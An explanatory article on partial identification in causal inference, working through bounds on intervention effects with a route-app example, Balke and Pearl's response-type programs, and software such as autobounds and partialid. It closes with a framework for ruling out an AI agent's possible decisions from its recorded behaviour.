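# Partial identifiability of future agent behaviour: predicting a set of possible actions instead of one

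## What it means for behaviour to be partly determined

Partial identification is an approach in statistics and econometrics to questions that the available data cannot settle exactly. The analyst states assumptions, finds every explanation that fits both the assumptions and the data, and reports all the answers those explanations imply. The result is a set or an interval instead of a single number.

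The past behaviour of an agent, such as a person, firm, voter or AI system, often fits several accounts of what it believes and wants, and these accounts may imply different actions once circumstances change. The agent's future behaviour is then partly determined, meaning that an observer can rule out some actions but can't tell which of the rest the agent will take. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) applied this idea to AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They argue that if a system is competent in the environment where it was observed and picks the action it expects to be best, its behaviour there "partially determines" what it will do in a new environment.

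### Identification and estimation

An analyst may be unable to answer a question because the sample is too small or because the data are of the wrong kind. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) treats these as separate problems. Identification concerns what a researcher could conclude from a sample of unlimited size. Estimation, which Manski calls statistical inference, concerns the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. More data of the same kind make an estimate more precise, but identification improves only with new knowledge about the population or a different kind of data.

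Extrapolation is the simplest case. Suppose a researcher wants the average of some outcome at a value x₀ of another variable, but has no observations near x₀. Two models can agree wherever there are data and differ at x₀. No sample from the same source, however large, will separate them, so no statistical test will detect that the researcher has picked the wrong one. Assuming that the average outcome varies smoothly does not help, because smoothness implies only that the average at x₀ is similar to the average at points close enough to x₀, without specifying how close they must be.

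A valid model is one that fits the data distribution and every stated assumption. The identified set of a quantity contains each value that the quantity takes in some valid model. In symbols, let P be the distribution of the observed data, γ a complete model, and θ(γ) the quantity of interest in that model. If Γ₀(P) is the collection of models that satisfy the assumptions and generate exactly P, the identified set is

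{ θ(γ) : γ ∈ Γ₀(P) }.

If the set has one member, the quantity is point identified. If the set contains every logically possible value, the data and assumptions rule out nothing. Many problems fall between these extremes, which is why Manski writes that identification is not all-or-nothing.

*Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) uses this definition and adds that any larger set containing the identified set is still valid, but not sharp. A bound is sharp when some valid model reaches it or comes arbitrarily close, so nobody can tighten it without more data or assumptions. A bound that is not sharp includes values the analyst could have excluded. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a looser set an outer region and notes that it is often much easier to compute and sometimes good enough, for instance when the only question is whether a policy does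 harm.

### Structural causal models, interventions and shifts

Predicting behaviour in changed circumstances requires some account of what produces the behaviour. The usual tool is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines this model by four parts: observed variables, hidden causes, a function for each observed variable that sets its value from other variables and hidden causes, and a probability distribution over the hidden causes. To run the model, one draws values for the hidden causes from their distribution and evaluates the functions in order. Repeating this many times generates the distribution of the data.

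An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. The notation do(x) means that something outside the system has set the variable X to x. Bareinboim and colleagues use two hidden dice to show how seeing a value differs from setting it. An observer learns only the sum of the dice and their difference. If the observer sees a sum of 2, both dice show one and the difference must be zero. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the report doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is still zero with probability 1/6.

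In their medical example, some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which no one observes. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and physicians mostly give the drug to patients who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the data, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if a health authority gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if it gave the drug to nobody, 40% would. Resistance is an unobserved confounder, a hidden cause that influences two or more of the observed variables. Here it makes a drug that is harmful on average look beneficial.

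Bellot and colleagues use "shift" for any change, between the observed environment and the new one, in the function that sets a variable or in the distribution of its hidden causes. This includes interventions, such as a rule that makes every driver use a route app. It also includes changes that don't fix a variable at a constant value, such as an advertising campaign that changes who chooses the app.

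### Why observation does not fix behaviour under an intervention

Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, arrange causal questions in three layers: what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one layer does not determine the answers at the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions for the step from seeing to acting, because for every model there is another with the same observational data but different effects of interventions.

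One of their constructions illustrates why, using two fair coins as the hidden causes. In the first model, coin 1 decides whether a patient gets a treatment and coin 2 decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, the patient gets the treatment when the coins match and recovers when coin 1 shows heads. A treated patient also recovers if coin 1 shows tails and coin 2 shows heads, but this rule never applies without intervention because patients whose coins differ don't get the treatment. Both models therefore produce the same data, in which treatment and recovery look unrelated, and no amount of passive observation can tell them apart. If everyone is treated, the recovery rate stays at 1/2 in the first model but rises to 3/4 in the second, because the extra rule now applies.

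Agents can also have settled dispositions for situations they have never faced. For example, a driver may already be disposed to respond to a route app in a particular way without ever having opened one.

Two papers try to measure the gap. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines how far an analyst must go beyond the observed layer before the disagreement disappears. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that, in one family of models, the missing information about interventions grows with the square of the problem's size, even with infinite observational data. That family was built to be hard, so the result is weak evidence about typical cases.

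Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference, because observational data combined with assumptions about the causal structure often determine the effect of an intervention. When the data and assumptions don't determine the effect, they may still bound it.

### The route app, worked by hand

Suppose 60% of drivers in a city use a route app, and 45% of all drivers both use the app and take the motorway. A planner asks what share would take the motorway if everyone had to use the app.

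The 60% who use the app already do what the rule requires, so their routes stay the same and they contribute 0.45. The other 40% never appear in the data with the app. Let v be the fraction of them who would take the motorway if they had to use it. The share the planner wants is

0.45 + 0.40 × v.

The data contain no information about v, so we know only that it is a fraction between 0 and 1. Setting v = 0 gives 0.45 and setting v = 1 gives 0.85, so the identified set is the interval from 0.45 to 0.85. Its width, 0.40, is the share of drivers whom nobody has seen with the app.

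Both ends of the interval are sharp. A valid model in which every non-user would avoid the motorway if given the app reproduces the data exactly, and so does one in which every non-user would take it. Intermediate values of v give the points in between.

Three in four app users take the motorway (0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75). Predicting 75% for the whole city from this assumes v = 0.75, meaning that people who avoid the app would take the motorway as often as current users do if they used it. Perhaps they would, but they might also be locals who know the back streets. Molinari observes that assumptions of this type deliver point identification but may well fail in applications, and that the data cannot refute them.

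In general, for an action or outcome y under an intervention that sets X to x,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

This is the no-assumption bound, which Molinari calls the worst-case bound. If an outcome is measured on a scale from y₀ to y₁, its average under the intervention lies between E[Y | x] P(x) + y₀ (1 − P(x)) and E[Y | x] P(x) + y₁ (1 − P(x)). The width of this interval is (y₁ − y₀)(1 − P(x)). If nobody in the data used the app, P(x) is zero and the interval covers the whole scale, which is the extrapolation problem again.

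"No-assumption" is a slight exaggeration, because the calculation relies on each driver's route depending only on that driver's own use of the app. Molinari lists this condition under its usual name, the stable unit treatment value assumption. It is doubtful for traffic. If the remaining 40% join and many take the motorway, it slows down, and the app may start sending some of the original users elsewhere, in which case 0.45 is no longer a lower bound.

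The bounds are also less informative for comparisons. Suppose a further 10% of all drivers take the motorway without the app. By the same reasoning, if nobody used the app, the motorway share would lie between 0.10 and 0.70. The effect of the app is the share if everyone used it minus the share if nobody did, so it lies between 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 and 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. Molinari shows that worst-case bounds on an effect always include zero. The planner therefore cannot tell from these data alone whether the app draws drivers to the motorway or away from it.

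With more than two actions, intervals that are sharp individually may not be sharp jointly. Suppose the 15% of drivers who use the app and avoid the motorway split into 10% on the coast road and 5% on the ring road. Under the rule, the motorway's share lies between 0.45 and 0.85, the coast road's between 0.10 and 0.50, and the ring road's between 0.05 and 0.45. Each interval is sharp on its own, but the three shares can't all reach their upper ends, because those add up to 1.80. The three intervals together therefore give an outer region for the whole pattern of traffic; the sharp set contains only the combinations within them that add up to one.

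### Confidence intervals and probability forecasts

The interval from 0.45 to 0.85 differs from a confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample. If the planner's figures came from 1,000 randomly chosen drivers, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.03 around the lower end and 0.02 around the upper. With 100,000 drivers, both margins would shrink to about 0.003 or less, but the two ends would still be 0.40 apart. A real study has both kinds of uncertainty, and statisticians have methods for putting confidence intervals around bounds.

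The identified set also differs from a probability forecast. A forecast that gives a 90% chance that the share will fall between 0.45 and 0.85 leaves a 10% chance that it will fall outside that range. If the assumptions hold and the data distribution is known, the share must fall within the identified set. But the set gives no reason to think that 0.65, its midpoint, is more likely than 0.84. Turning the set into a forecast requires probabilities for v, which must come from outside the data.

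### What may be unknown about an agent

In the example, v represents whatever would lead non-users to one road or another. For a single agent, the unknown could be its beliefs. A driver will follow the app onto an unfamiliar street if they think it has data on roadworks, but not if they think its route is a guess. Bellot and colleagues treat an AI system as if it acted on its own structural causal model, called its world model. In their example, a medical AI's data fit two such models. When a second drug fixes the patients' blood pressure, the best treatment choice differs between the models, so an observer with only the behavioural data cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. Their set-up lets the observer see the utility each decision brought, so the uncertainty is about the system's beliefs.

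In other cases, the preferences are unknown. Someone who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights, and the two motives predict different choices once the city opens a fast road full of lights. Economists have worked on this problem since Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper on revealed preference. Molinari describes how they derived inequalities that a person's choices must satisfy if the person is optimising, and how Afriat and Varian later extended this work, in Varian's case to choices not yet observed.

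The last possibility arises only when agents affect one another. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only their own choice. For example, two drivers might choose between a north road and a south road of equal length, each wanting the emptier one. In one equilibrium, the first driver takes the north road and the second takes the south road. In another, they swap. An observer could know everything about both drivers' beliefs and preferences and still have two predictions. Molinari calls such a model incomplete because it yields several predictions and has no rule for choosing among them.

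### Origins

Researchers derived bounds on parameters before there was a theory of partial identification. Molinari traces the first examples to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression under measurement error, and to Jacob Marschak and William Andrews, who in 1944 used economic theory to bound the parameters of production functions.

The no-assumption bound dates from the end of the 1980s. James Robins published bounds on treatment effects in 1989, in work on AIDS treatment trials. In the same year, Charles Manski studied the missing-data problem of finding what fraction of homeless people have a home six months later when interviewers can find only some of them again. The people the interviewers could not find correspond to the drivers without the app. Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper that became a journal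 article in 1990, addresses the same problem for treatments, where the outcome a person would have had under the other treatment is, in effect, also missing data.

The subject next advanced through work on medical trials in which some patients do not take the treatment they were offered. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2015) note in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* that the treatment's effect cannot be identified in such trials without untestable assumptions, although the data often carry some information about it. In 1994 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed how to extract that information by computer, using linear programming to find the smallest and largest possible effects.

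## Computing bounds from a causal model

To find an identified set, an analyst has to search through every valid model. For the route app this took one line of algebra, because the fraction v was the only quantity the data left undetermined. Problems with more variables need a method a computer can carry out, and most of those in use derive from Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994). The procedure has four steps.

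1. State the query, which is the quantity to bound. An example is the share of drivers who would take the motorway if everyone used the app.
2. List the assumptions. A causal diagram records many of them: it has an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another, and a separate mark wherever variables may share a hidden cause.
3. Replace the hidden causes with a finite list of response types. Each type specifies how one kind of person or system would behave in every situation the diagram allows.
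4. Consider all the ways of dividing probability among the types that reproduce the data. Find the smallest and the largest value of the query among them.

The minimum and maximum values are the ends of the sharp bound. Finding each one is what mathematicians call a program, a problem of minimising or maximising a quantity subject to a list of conditions.

### Response types

Nobody knows all the hidden causes of a driver's route, which might include income, mood, the weather and a dislike of lorries, and some of these vary continuously. But if a driver either uses the app or doesn't, and either takes the motorway or doesn't, the route can depend on the app in only four ways: the driver takes the motorway always, never, only with the app, or only without it. Drivers who share a pattern will respond alike to any rule about the app, whatever their reasons, so the analyst can put them in one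 group and consider only its size.

Balke and Pearl use an example with two party guests to show how such types help predict behaviour from past behaviour. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays at home, he stays at home 90% of the time. Neither of them came tonight, and the problem is to work out whether Bob would have come if Ann had.

On any given night, Bob either comes whatever Ann does, stays away whatever she does, copies her, or does the opposite. Let t be the probability that he comes whatever she does, and suppose that no hidden cause affects both guests. The two observed frequencies then fix the other probabilities at 0.9 − t for copying Ann, 0.1 − t for doing the opposite, and t for staying away whatever she does. None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.1. Since Ann and Bob both stayed at home tonight, he was either copying her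 or staying away whatever she did, which have a combined probability of 0.9. The chance that he would have come if Ann had is therefore (0.9 − t) / 0.9, which lies between 8/9 and 1. If the analyst also assumes that Bob never does the opposite of Ann, t must be 0.1, and the identified set shrinks to the single value 8/9.

### Why a finite list loses nothing

If every observed variable has finitely many possible values, only finitely many functions can relate each one to its observed causes. Each setting of the hidden causes determines one such function per variable. Grouping the settings that give the same functions therefore produces finitely many groups, even if there are infinitely many settings. Moving all of a group's probability onto one of its settings doesn't change the distribution of the data or the effect of any intervention.

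This argument works directly when the variables that share a hidden cause all share the same one. It needs more care when independent hidden causes overlap. Suppose Z influences X and X influences Y, while one hidden cause affects Z and Y and a separate one affects X and Y. How Y responds to X depends on both hidden causes, so the analyst cannot sort the values of one without knowing the other. Balke and Pearl found a finite list for one particular diagram, but their construction does not carry over directly to others.

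Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, proved that a finite list exists for every diagram with discrete observed variables. They call the models built from such a list canonical. Every structural causal model has a canonical counterpart with the same diagram that gives the same observational data, the same effects of interventions and the same answers about what would have happened otherwise.

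Their theorem also gives the number of states each hidden cause needs. A confounded component is a group of variables linked by shared hidden causes, either directly or through a chain of other variables. The number of states is found by counting the functions from each variable's observed causes to its own values, then multiplying the counts for all variables in the component. In the chain above, if every variable has two values, Z has 2 functions, X has 4 and Y has 4, so each hidden cause needs 32 states. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) points out that the probabilities of these states still vary continuously, so the search is over finitely many unknown numbers that can take infinitely many values.

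### The route app's eight unknowns

From here on, 15% of drivers in the route app example take the motorway without the app, instead of the earlier 10%. The data then consist of four shares: 45% of drivers use the app and take the motorway, 15% use it and take another road, 15% take the motorway without it, and 25% take another road without it. The only assumptions are that app use may influence the route, the route doesn't influence app use, and hidden causes may influence both.

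A driver's type specifies whether the driver uses the app and which of the four route patterns they follow. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 types, with unknown shares q₁ to q₈.

| Share | Uses the app | Route without the app | Route with the app | Counts towards the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | no | other | other | no |
| q₂ | no | other | motorway | yes |
| q₃ | no | motorway | other | no |
| q₄ | no | motorway | motorway | yes |
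| q₅ | yes | other | other | no |
| q₆ | yes | other | motorway | yes |
| q₇ | yes | motorway | other | no |
| q₈ | yes | motorway | motorway | yes |

The data show each driver's route only for the driver's actual choice about the app, so each observed share is the sum of two unknowns:

q₁ + q₂ = 0.25  
q₃ + q₄ = 0.15  
q₅ + q₇ = 0.15  
q₆ + q₈ = 0.45

No share can be negative. The query, the motorway share if everyone used the app, is q₂ + q₄ + q₆ + q₈. The last equation fixes q₆ + q₈ at 0.45, so the query equals 0.45 + q₂ + q₄. Its minimum is 0.45, when q₂ and q₄ are both zero. Its maximum is 0.85, when q₂ and q₄ take the largest values the first two equations allow, 0.25 and 0.15. These are the bounds found earlier, and the earlier fraction v is (q₂ + q₄) / 0.40.

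The same eight unknowns can be used to bound other quantities, such as the app's effect on the motorway share. This effect is the share of drivers the app would move onto the motorway minus the share it would move off, or (q₂ + q₆) − (q₃ + q₇). With these data, it lies between −0.30 and 0.70.

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes how experiments add equations of the same kind. Suppose the city took the app away from a random sample of drivers and half of them used the motorway. The new equation would be q₃ + q₄ + q₇ + q₈ = 0.50. This would narrow the bounds on the app's effect by showing how users behave without it. The bounds on the motorway share under compulsory use would remain 0.45 and 0.85, because the experiment doesn't show how non-users would behave with the app.

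### Assuming that the app never turns a motorway driver away

Now suppose the planner believes that every driver who would take the motorway without the app would also take it with the app. This rules out two types, so q₃ and q₇ become zero. The 15% of drivers who take the motorway without the app must then all belong to q₄, and the query becomes 0.60 + q₂. Since q₂ lies between 0 and 0.25, the identified set runs from 0.60 to 0.85.

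Economists call this assumption monotone treatment response, after a 1997 paper by Manski. In general, for a two-valued treatment X and outcome Y, it gives

P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0).

The lower end is now the observed motorway share, 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The upper end is unchanged because the assumption does not restrict how drivers who currently avoid both the app and the motorway would behave.

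This assumption cannot be tested against the data, because even with q₃ and q₇ at zero, the other six shares can be chosen to match any four observed shares. It also rules out a negative effect of the app, so a planner who relies on it cannot present "the app does not reduce motorway traffic" as a finding. The assumption is questionable for a route app, which is partly meant to steer people away from a jammed motorway. A weaker version assumes only that at most 5% of drivers belong to the two types that the app would turn away, and the lower end is then 0.55.

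When the assumptions conflict with the data, no division of probability among the types satisfies all the equations, so the program has no solution. At least one assumption must then be false, or the data must be wrong.

### Bounds from a randomised offer

Balke and Pearl analyse trials with imperfect compliance using three two-valued variables: whether a person is offered a treatment, whether they take it, and the outcome. Hidden causes may influence both taking the treatment and the outcome. Balke and Pearl assume that the offer is random, and therefore unrelated to the hidden causes, and that it affects the outcome only by changing whether the person takes the treatment. A variable with these properties is called an instrument.

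People can respond to the offer in four ways. They may take the treatment always, never, only if offered it or only if not offered it. The outcome can respond to the treatment in four ways as well, which makes 16 types. The data provide eight numbers, four for people who received the offer and four for those who did not. Balke and Pearl solved the program in symbols, so that anyone can put data into a formula. Write p(yd|z) for the probability of outcome y and treatment d among people with offer z. If everyone took the treatment, the probability of outcome 1 would be at least the largest of

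- p(11|0)
- p(11|1)
- p(00|1) + p(11|1) − p(00|0) − p(01|0)
- p(10|1) + p(11|1) − p(01|0) − p(10|0)

and at most the smallest of

- 1 − p(01|0)
- 1 − p(01|1)
- p(10|1) + p(00|0) + p(11|1) + p(11|0)
- p(00|1) + p(10|0) + p(11|1) + p(11|0).

The first two entries in each list are no-assumption bounds, one from people with the offer and one from people without it. Both groups are random samples of the same population, so the true value must satisfy both bounds. The remaining entries combine the two samples and are hard to guess without solving the program.

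Balke and Pearl's example is a fictional lawsuit over an antacid called PeptAid. A marketing firm mails free samples to a random 10% of households. Of the people who took the drug, 50% have ulcers, compared with 26% of those who did not, and a man who took it and developed an ulcer sues the firm and the drug's producer. The no-assumption bound on the pooled data puts the drug's effect on the ulcer rate between −0.41 and 0.59. Intersecting the bounds from households that were and were not sent samples narrows this to between −0.36 and 0.01, which still allows for slight harm. The full program gives −0.23 to −0.15, so on average the drug prevents ulcers. The raw comparison is misleading because people with stomach trouble are more likely to take an antacid.

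The plaintiff still wins. His lawyer uses the same 16 types to show that, among people who received the sample, took the drug and developed an ulcer, as the plaintiff did, at most 7% would have developed one without the drug. A narrow, correct bound on an average can therefore be misleading about a particular person.

Balke and Pearl made up the figures to bring out this contrast, and real instruments rarely give such narrow bounds. In their data, only 31% of the households that received a free sample used the drug, compared with 64% of the others, although a marketing campaign would be expected to increase use.

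### From linear to polynomial programs

In all the programs so far, the query and the conditions only add and subtract unknown shares. The lawsuit's question about people like the plaintiff also divides by a share, but that share is known from the data. These programs are linear, so standard software finds their exact optimum quickly. A program is nonlinear when it multiplies one unknown by another, which happens when the diagram contains independent hidden causes and the query depends on more than one of them.

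Suppose the planner also records whether drivers arrive on time, and that 60% of motorway drivers and 40% of the rest do, whether or not they use the app. Suppose, too, that punctuality depends only on the route and on luck, and that luck is independent of everything that influences app use or route. If everyone used the app and a share w took the motorway, the share arriving on time would be 0.4 + 0.2w. Without the monotone assumption, w could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, so the share arriving on time would be between 0.49 and 0.57.

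The planner might instead want the share of drivers who would be on time with the app and late without it. Let a be the share of drivers whom the app would move onto the motorway and b the share it would move off. Let r be the probability that a driver's luck is such that only the motorway gets them there on time, and s the probability that only another road does. The query is a × r + b × s, and the data determine none of these four quantities. The data fix the difference r − s at 0.2, but the query still contains products of unknowns. Solving this small case by hand gives bounds of 0 and 0.54. With more variables, products of three or more unknowns appear and the program becomes polynomial.

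*An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) showed that essentially all partial identification problems with discrete data reduce to polynomial programs. Solving these exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance. Balke and Pearl had already pointed out that many solvers can also report an interval that is too narrow and may exclude the truth. These solvers improve a solution step by step and stop when no small change improves it further, even if the best solution is somewhere else. An interval that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because someone may use it to rule out behaviour that is possible.

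Duarte and colleagues avoid this by starting with wide bounds and narrowing them. Their Python package, autobounds, uses branch and bound. It divides the space of unknown probabilities into regions and replaces the polynomial in each region with a simpler expression that gives a guaranteed limit on its value. It then discards regions that cannot contain the optimum and divides the others further. Throughout the search, the program keeps an interval that is guaranteed to contain the sharp one and calculates how much narrower it could still become. A user can therefore stop the search early and still have valid bounds.

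In nonlinear problems, the values of the query that fit the data may also have gaps between them. The interval from the smallest to the largest value then includes values outside the identified set.

### How the programs grow

If a variable has m possible values and its observed causes can take k combinations of values, it has mᵏ response types. A two-valued variable therefore has 4 response types with one two-valued cause, 16 with two, 256 with three and 65,536 with four. The number of joint response types in a confounded component is the product of the numbers for its variables.

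Many of the types are redundant, though, because they affect the data and the query in the same way. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) uses this to shrink Balke's program for a treatment and an outcome with n levels each. The original program has nⁿ × n unknowns, while the equivalent smaller one has at most 2ᵏ × n², where k is the number of hypothetical outcomes in the query. With ten levels and two hypothetical outcomes, this reduces 100 billion unknowns to at most 400 and gives the same bounds.

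When no exact reduction is available, the analyst can leave out some of the conditions, as *The Causal Marginal Polytope for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) does. More models then qualify, so the result is an outer region, which contains the exact region and may be larger.

Zhang and colleagues use random sampling instead. They start from a probability distribution over canonical models, update it on the data, draw thousands of models from the result and report the range of answers. In a test with two variables and 1,000 simulated observations, this range matched the known sharp bound of 0 to 0.68. In another test, each of three variables had ten values, and their formula would give each hidden cause 10²¹ states. The sampler tracks only the states it has assigned to an observation, and it produced an interval of 0.49 to 0.85 around a true value of 0.64. However, random draws may miss extreme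 models, which makes the interval too narrow. Bellot and Dhir have also trained a neural network that estimates the set from the data without forming a program.

### A test for linearity, and the partialid package

Linear programs are much easier to solve, so it helps to know in advance whether a problem is linear. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2020), by Michael Sachs and colleagues, describes a class of diagrams and queries that always lead to linear programs. The R package causaloptim returns formulas for the bounds in these cases. A problem outside this class may still be linear.

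A paper of November 2026 by the lead author of the 2025 work on AI agents closes part of that gap. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, provided that no confounded component has more than two hidden causes and that every combination of observed values has positive probability. The sharp bounds are then the optimum of one linear program exactly when the diagram and the query pass three tests:

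- Any confounded component that the query doesn't depend on must be flexible enough to reproduce whatever data of the right form turn up, so that leaving it out hides no contradiction.
- Any component that remains must be a single unconfounded variable, or have one hidden cause, or have two of which one reaches every variable in the component that has an observed cause.
- Once the analyst has filled in everything the data determine, the query must contain no product of unknowns from different components.

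Punctuality under compulsory app use passes these tests, because the data give the punctuality rate for each road. The share of drivers who would be on time only because of the app fails the third test. The criterion also covers some trials that Sachs and colleagues' conditions exclude. Suppose a hidden cause affects both the offer of a treatment and whether people take it, but has no link with the outcome or with the separate hidden cause that affects both treatment and outcome. Bellot shows that Balke and Pearl's bounds on the treatment's effect stay the same in this case.

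His Python package, partialid, applies the criterion, chooses a solver and reports whether it can certify the interval as sharp. The introductory example uses job-training data that records who received training and who found work. The query is the share of people who would be employed if everyone were trained. The assumptions are that training comes before employment and never prevents anyone from finding work. The package returns the interval 0.557 to 0.857 and marks it as sharp.

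A rounded version of the data shows where these numbers come from. In it, 35% of people are trained and employed, 15% are trained and unemployed, 20% are untrained and employed, and 30% are untrained and unemployed. Without the monotone assumption, the bounds are 0.35 and 0.85. Under the assumption, the 20% who are untrained but employed would also be employed if trained, so the lower bound rises to 0.55. The remaining width of 0.30 is the share who are untrained and unemployed.

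Bellot compared partialid with autobounds on six small problems, and the intervals agreed. His package took at most 14 milliseconds, while autobounds took between half a second and 25 seconds. The comparison favours partialid because the package can reduce all six problems to a linear program or a single value. He did not compare them on problems that fail his criterion, for which branch and bound is the general method.

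The theorem allows at most two hidden causes per component, and realistic cases can exceed this limit. Income might affect both app use and route, working hours might affect route and departure time, and a fondness for gadgets might affect departure time and app use through a smart alarm clock. These three independent causes put the three variables in one component, so the theorem no longer applies. The package can then treat the causes as one large hidden cause. This discards the information that they are independent, so the resulting interval is valid, but the package does not certify it as sharp. Bellot leaves open which diagrams with three or more hidden causes are linear.

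### Continuous outcomes

An outcome such as a travel time or a sum of money can respond to its causes in infinitely many ways, so there is no longer a finite list of types. The simplest remedy is to divide the scale into categories, such as arriving within 30 minutes or later. This discards detail but is safe for an outcome that influences nothing else in the diagram. Dividing a treatment into categories can make the bounds wrong. Suppose a trial records doses only as "low" or "high", and a randomised offer leads some people who would have taken a high dose anyway to take an even higher one. The offer then affects their health without changing their recorded treatment, which violates one of the assumptions behind Balke and Pearl's bounds.

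Some continuous problems still have useful bounds, such as the no-assumption bound on an average. For trials with imperfect compliance, Balke and Pearl's program requires an outcome with finitely many values. Zhang and Bareinboim study these trials with a continuous outcome in *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*.

Questions about what would have happened otherwise are harder to answer. *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies the expected outcome under treatment for an untreated person whose actual outcome is known. The treatment is two-valued, the outcome is continuous, and there is no unobserved confounder, so the average effect of the treatment is point identified. In one of the paper's examples, two models agree on all the data and on the effects of every intervention,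 but for an untreated person whose outcome was 0, one gives an expected outcome of 1 under treatment and the other about 1.11. The paper proves that other models can give answers arbitrarily close to the ends of the outcome scale, even if outcomes vary smoothly with the hidden causes.

Melnychuk and colleagues get informative bounds by limiting how sharply the outcome can depend on combinations of hidden causes. On a map whose coordinates are two hidden causes, contour lines would join the points with equal outcomes, and the model caps how much these lines may bend. With a cap of zero, the model includes earlier methods that give a single answer, and with no cap the bounds become uninformative again. The analyst has to choose a value in between.

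## From bounds on expected utility to actions ruled out

So far the bounds have been on quantities such as the share of drivers on a motorway or the average effect of a drug. To predict an agent, the observer bounds the utility the agent expects from each action, then checks whether any action is worth less than another in every valid model. If one is, an agent that picks what it believes to be best will not take it.

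Bellot and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which an observer can rule out an action. The observer can compute whether the condition holds from records of the agent's past behaviour.

### The agent and the observer

In this framework, the agent sees some inputs (the context, C) and makes a decision, D, which results in a utility, Y, between 0 and 1. The utility might be a training reward or some other measurable target. The agent has a world model that covers these variables and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Bellot and colleagues define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from the model, such as "treatment 1 leads to recovery with probability 0.8". They make no claim about how the system works inside. There are separate arguments for attributing world models to capable agents, including a proof in *General agents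 contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) for agents that can generalise to tasks with many steps.

The observer records the contexts, decisions, utilities and any other variables of interest, but sees neither the agent's world model nor the true mechanisms of the environment. From the records, the observer can work out what would happen if the agent always made decision d. The probability of context c and outcome y would be

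P_d(c, y) = P(c) × P(y | c, d).

This formula works because the agent's decision depends only on inputs that the observer also records, which rules out the unobserved confounders that would make it wrong in most observational data. Among cases with the same context, the agent's varying decisions are therefore as good as a randomised experiment. The formula also requires the agent to have tried every decision in every context, which excludes agents that always respond to a context in the same way. Bellot and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable for a system that explored for a while before settling on a policy.

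Linking the records to the agent's beliefs requires assuming that the agent is grounded. An agent is grounded if, for every decision d, its world model gives the same distribution over all the variables as the real environment. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. But grounding covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions. A medical AI's world model can be exactly right about how often each treatment works and still be wrong about what would happen if something other than the treatment changed the patients' blood pressure.

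The observer can therefore predict a grounded agent's decision in the environment where they collected the records, by computing which decision has the highest expected utility. After a shift, the decision with the highest expected utility may differ between valid models.

### The preference gap

For two decisions d and d*, a shift σ and a context c, the preference gap is

Δ(d > d*) = E[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E[Y | do(σ, d*), c],

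where both expectations come from the agent's world model. A positive gap means that the agent prefers d, and a negative gap that it prefers d*. Since utility runs from 0 to 1, the gap lies between −1 and 1. The definition assumes that the agent knows about the shift. An agent that didn't know would carry on as before.

Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. For a given shift and context, an agent is weakly predictable if at least one decision is best in no valid model, and strongly predictable if the same decision is best in every valid model. The definitions coincide when there are only two decisions, but with ten, a weakly predictable agent may still have nine options left. Weak predictability can still be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

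To decide whether d* can be excluded, Bellot and colleagues look for an alternative d such that

min Δ(d > d*) > 0,

where the minimum is over all valid models. If such an alternative exists, the agent prefers it to d* whatever its world model is, so it will not choose d*. This is a pairwise elimination rule, because it compares d* with one rival at a time.

### Theorem 1

The theorem applies to interventions that set one or more variables, Z, to a value z. (The paper's later theorems deal with other shifts, with agents observed in several environments, and with an agent's beliefs about fairness and harm.) For each decision d, let

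L(d) = P_d(c, z) × E_d[Y | c, z] / (P_d(c, z) + m(d)),

U(d) = (P_d(c, z) × E_d[Y | c, z] + m(d)) / (P_d(c, z) + m(d)),

where m(d) = 1 − P_d(z).

Theorem 1 states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if L(d) > U(d*) for some pair of decisions d and d*. The observer can then rule out d*. Every term comes from the records:

- P_d(z) is how often Z had the value z without any intervention, when the agent made decision d.
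- m(d) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value, so that the intervention would change it.
- P_d(c, z) is how often the context was c and Z was also z.
- E_d[Y | c, z] is the average utility in the cases where both were true.

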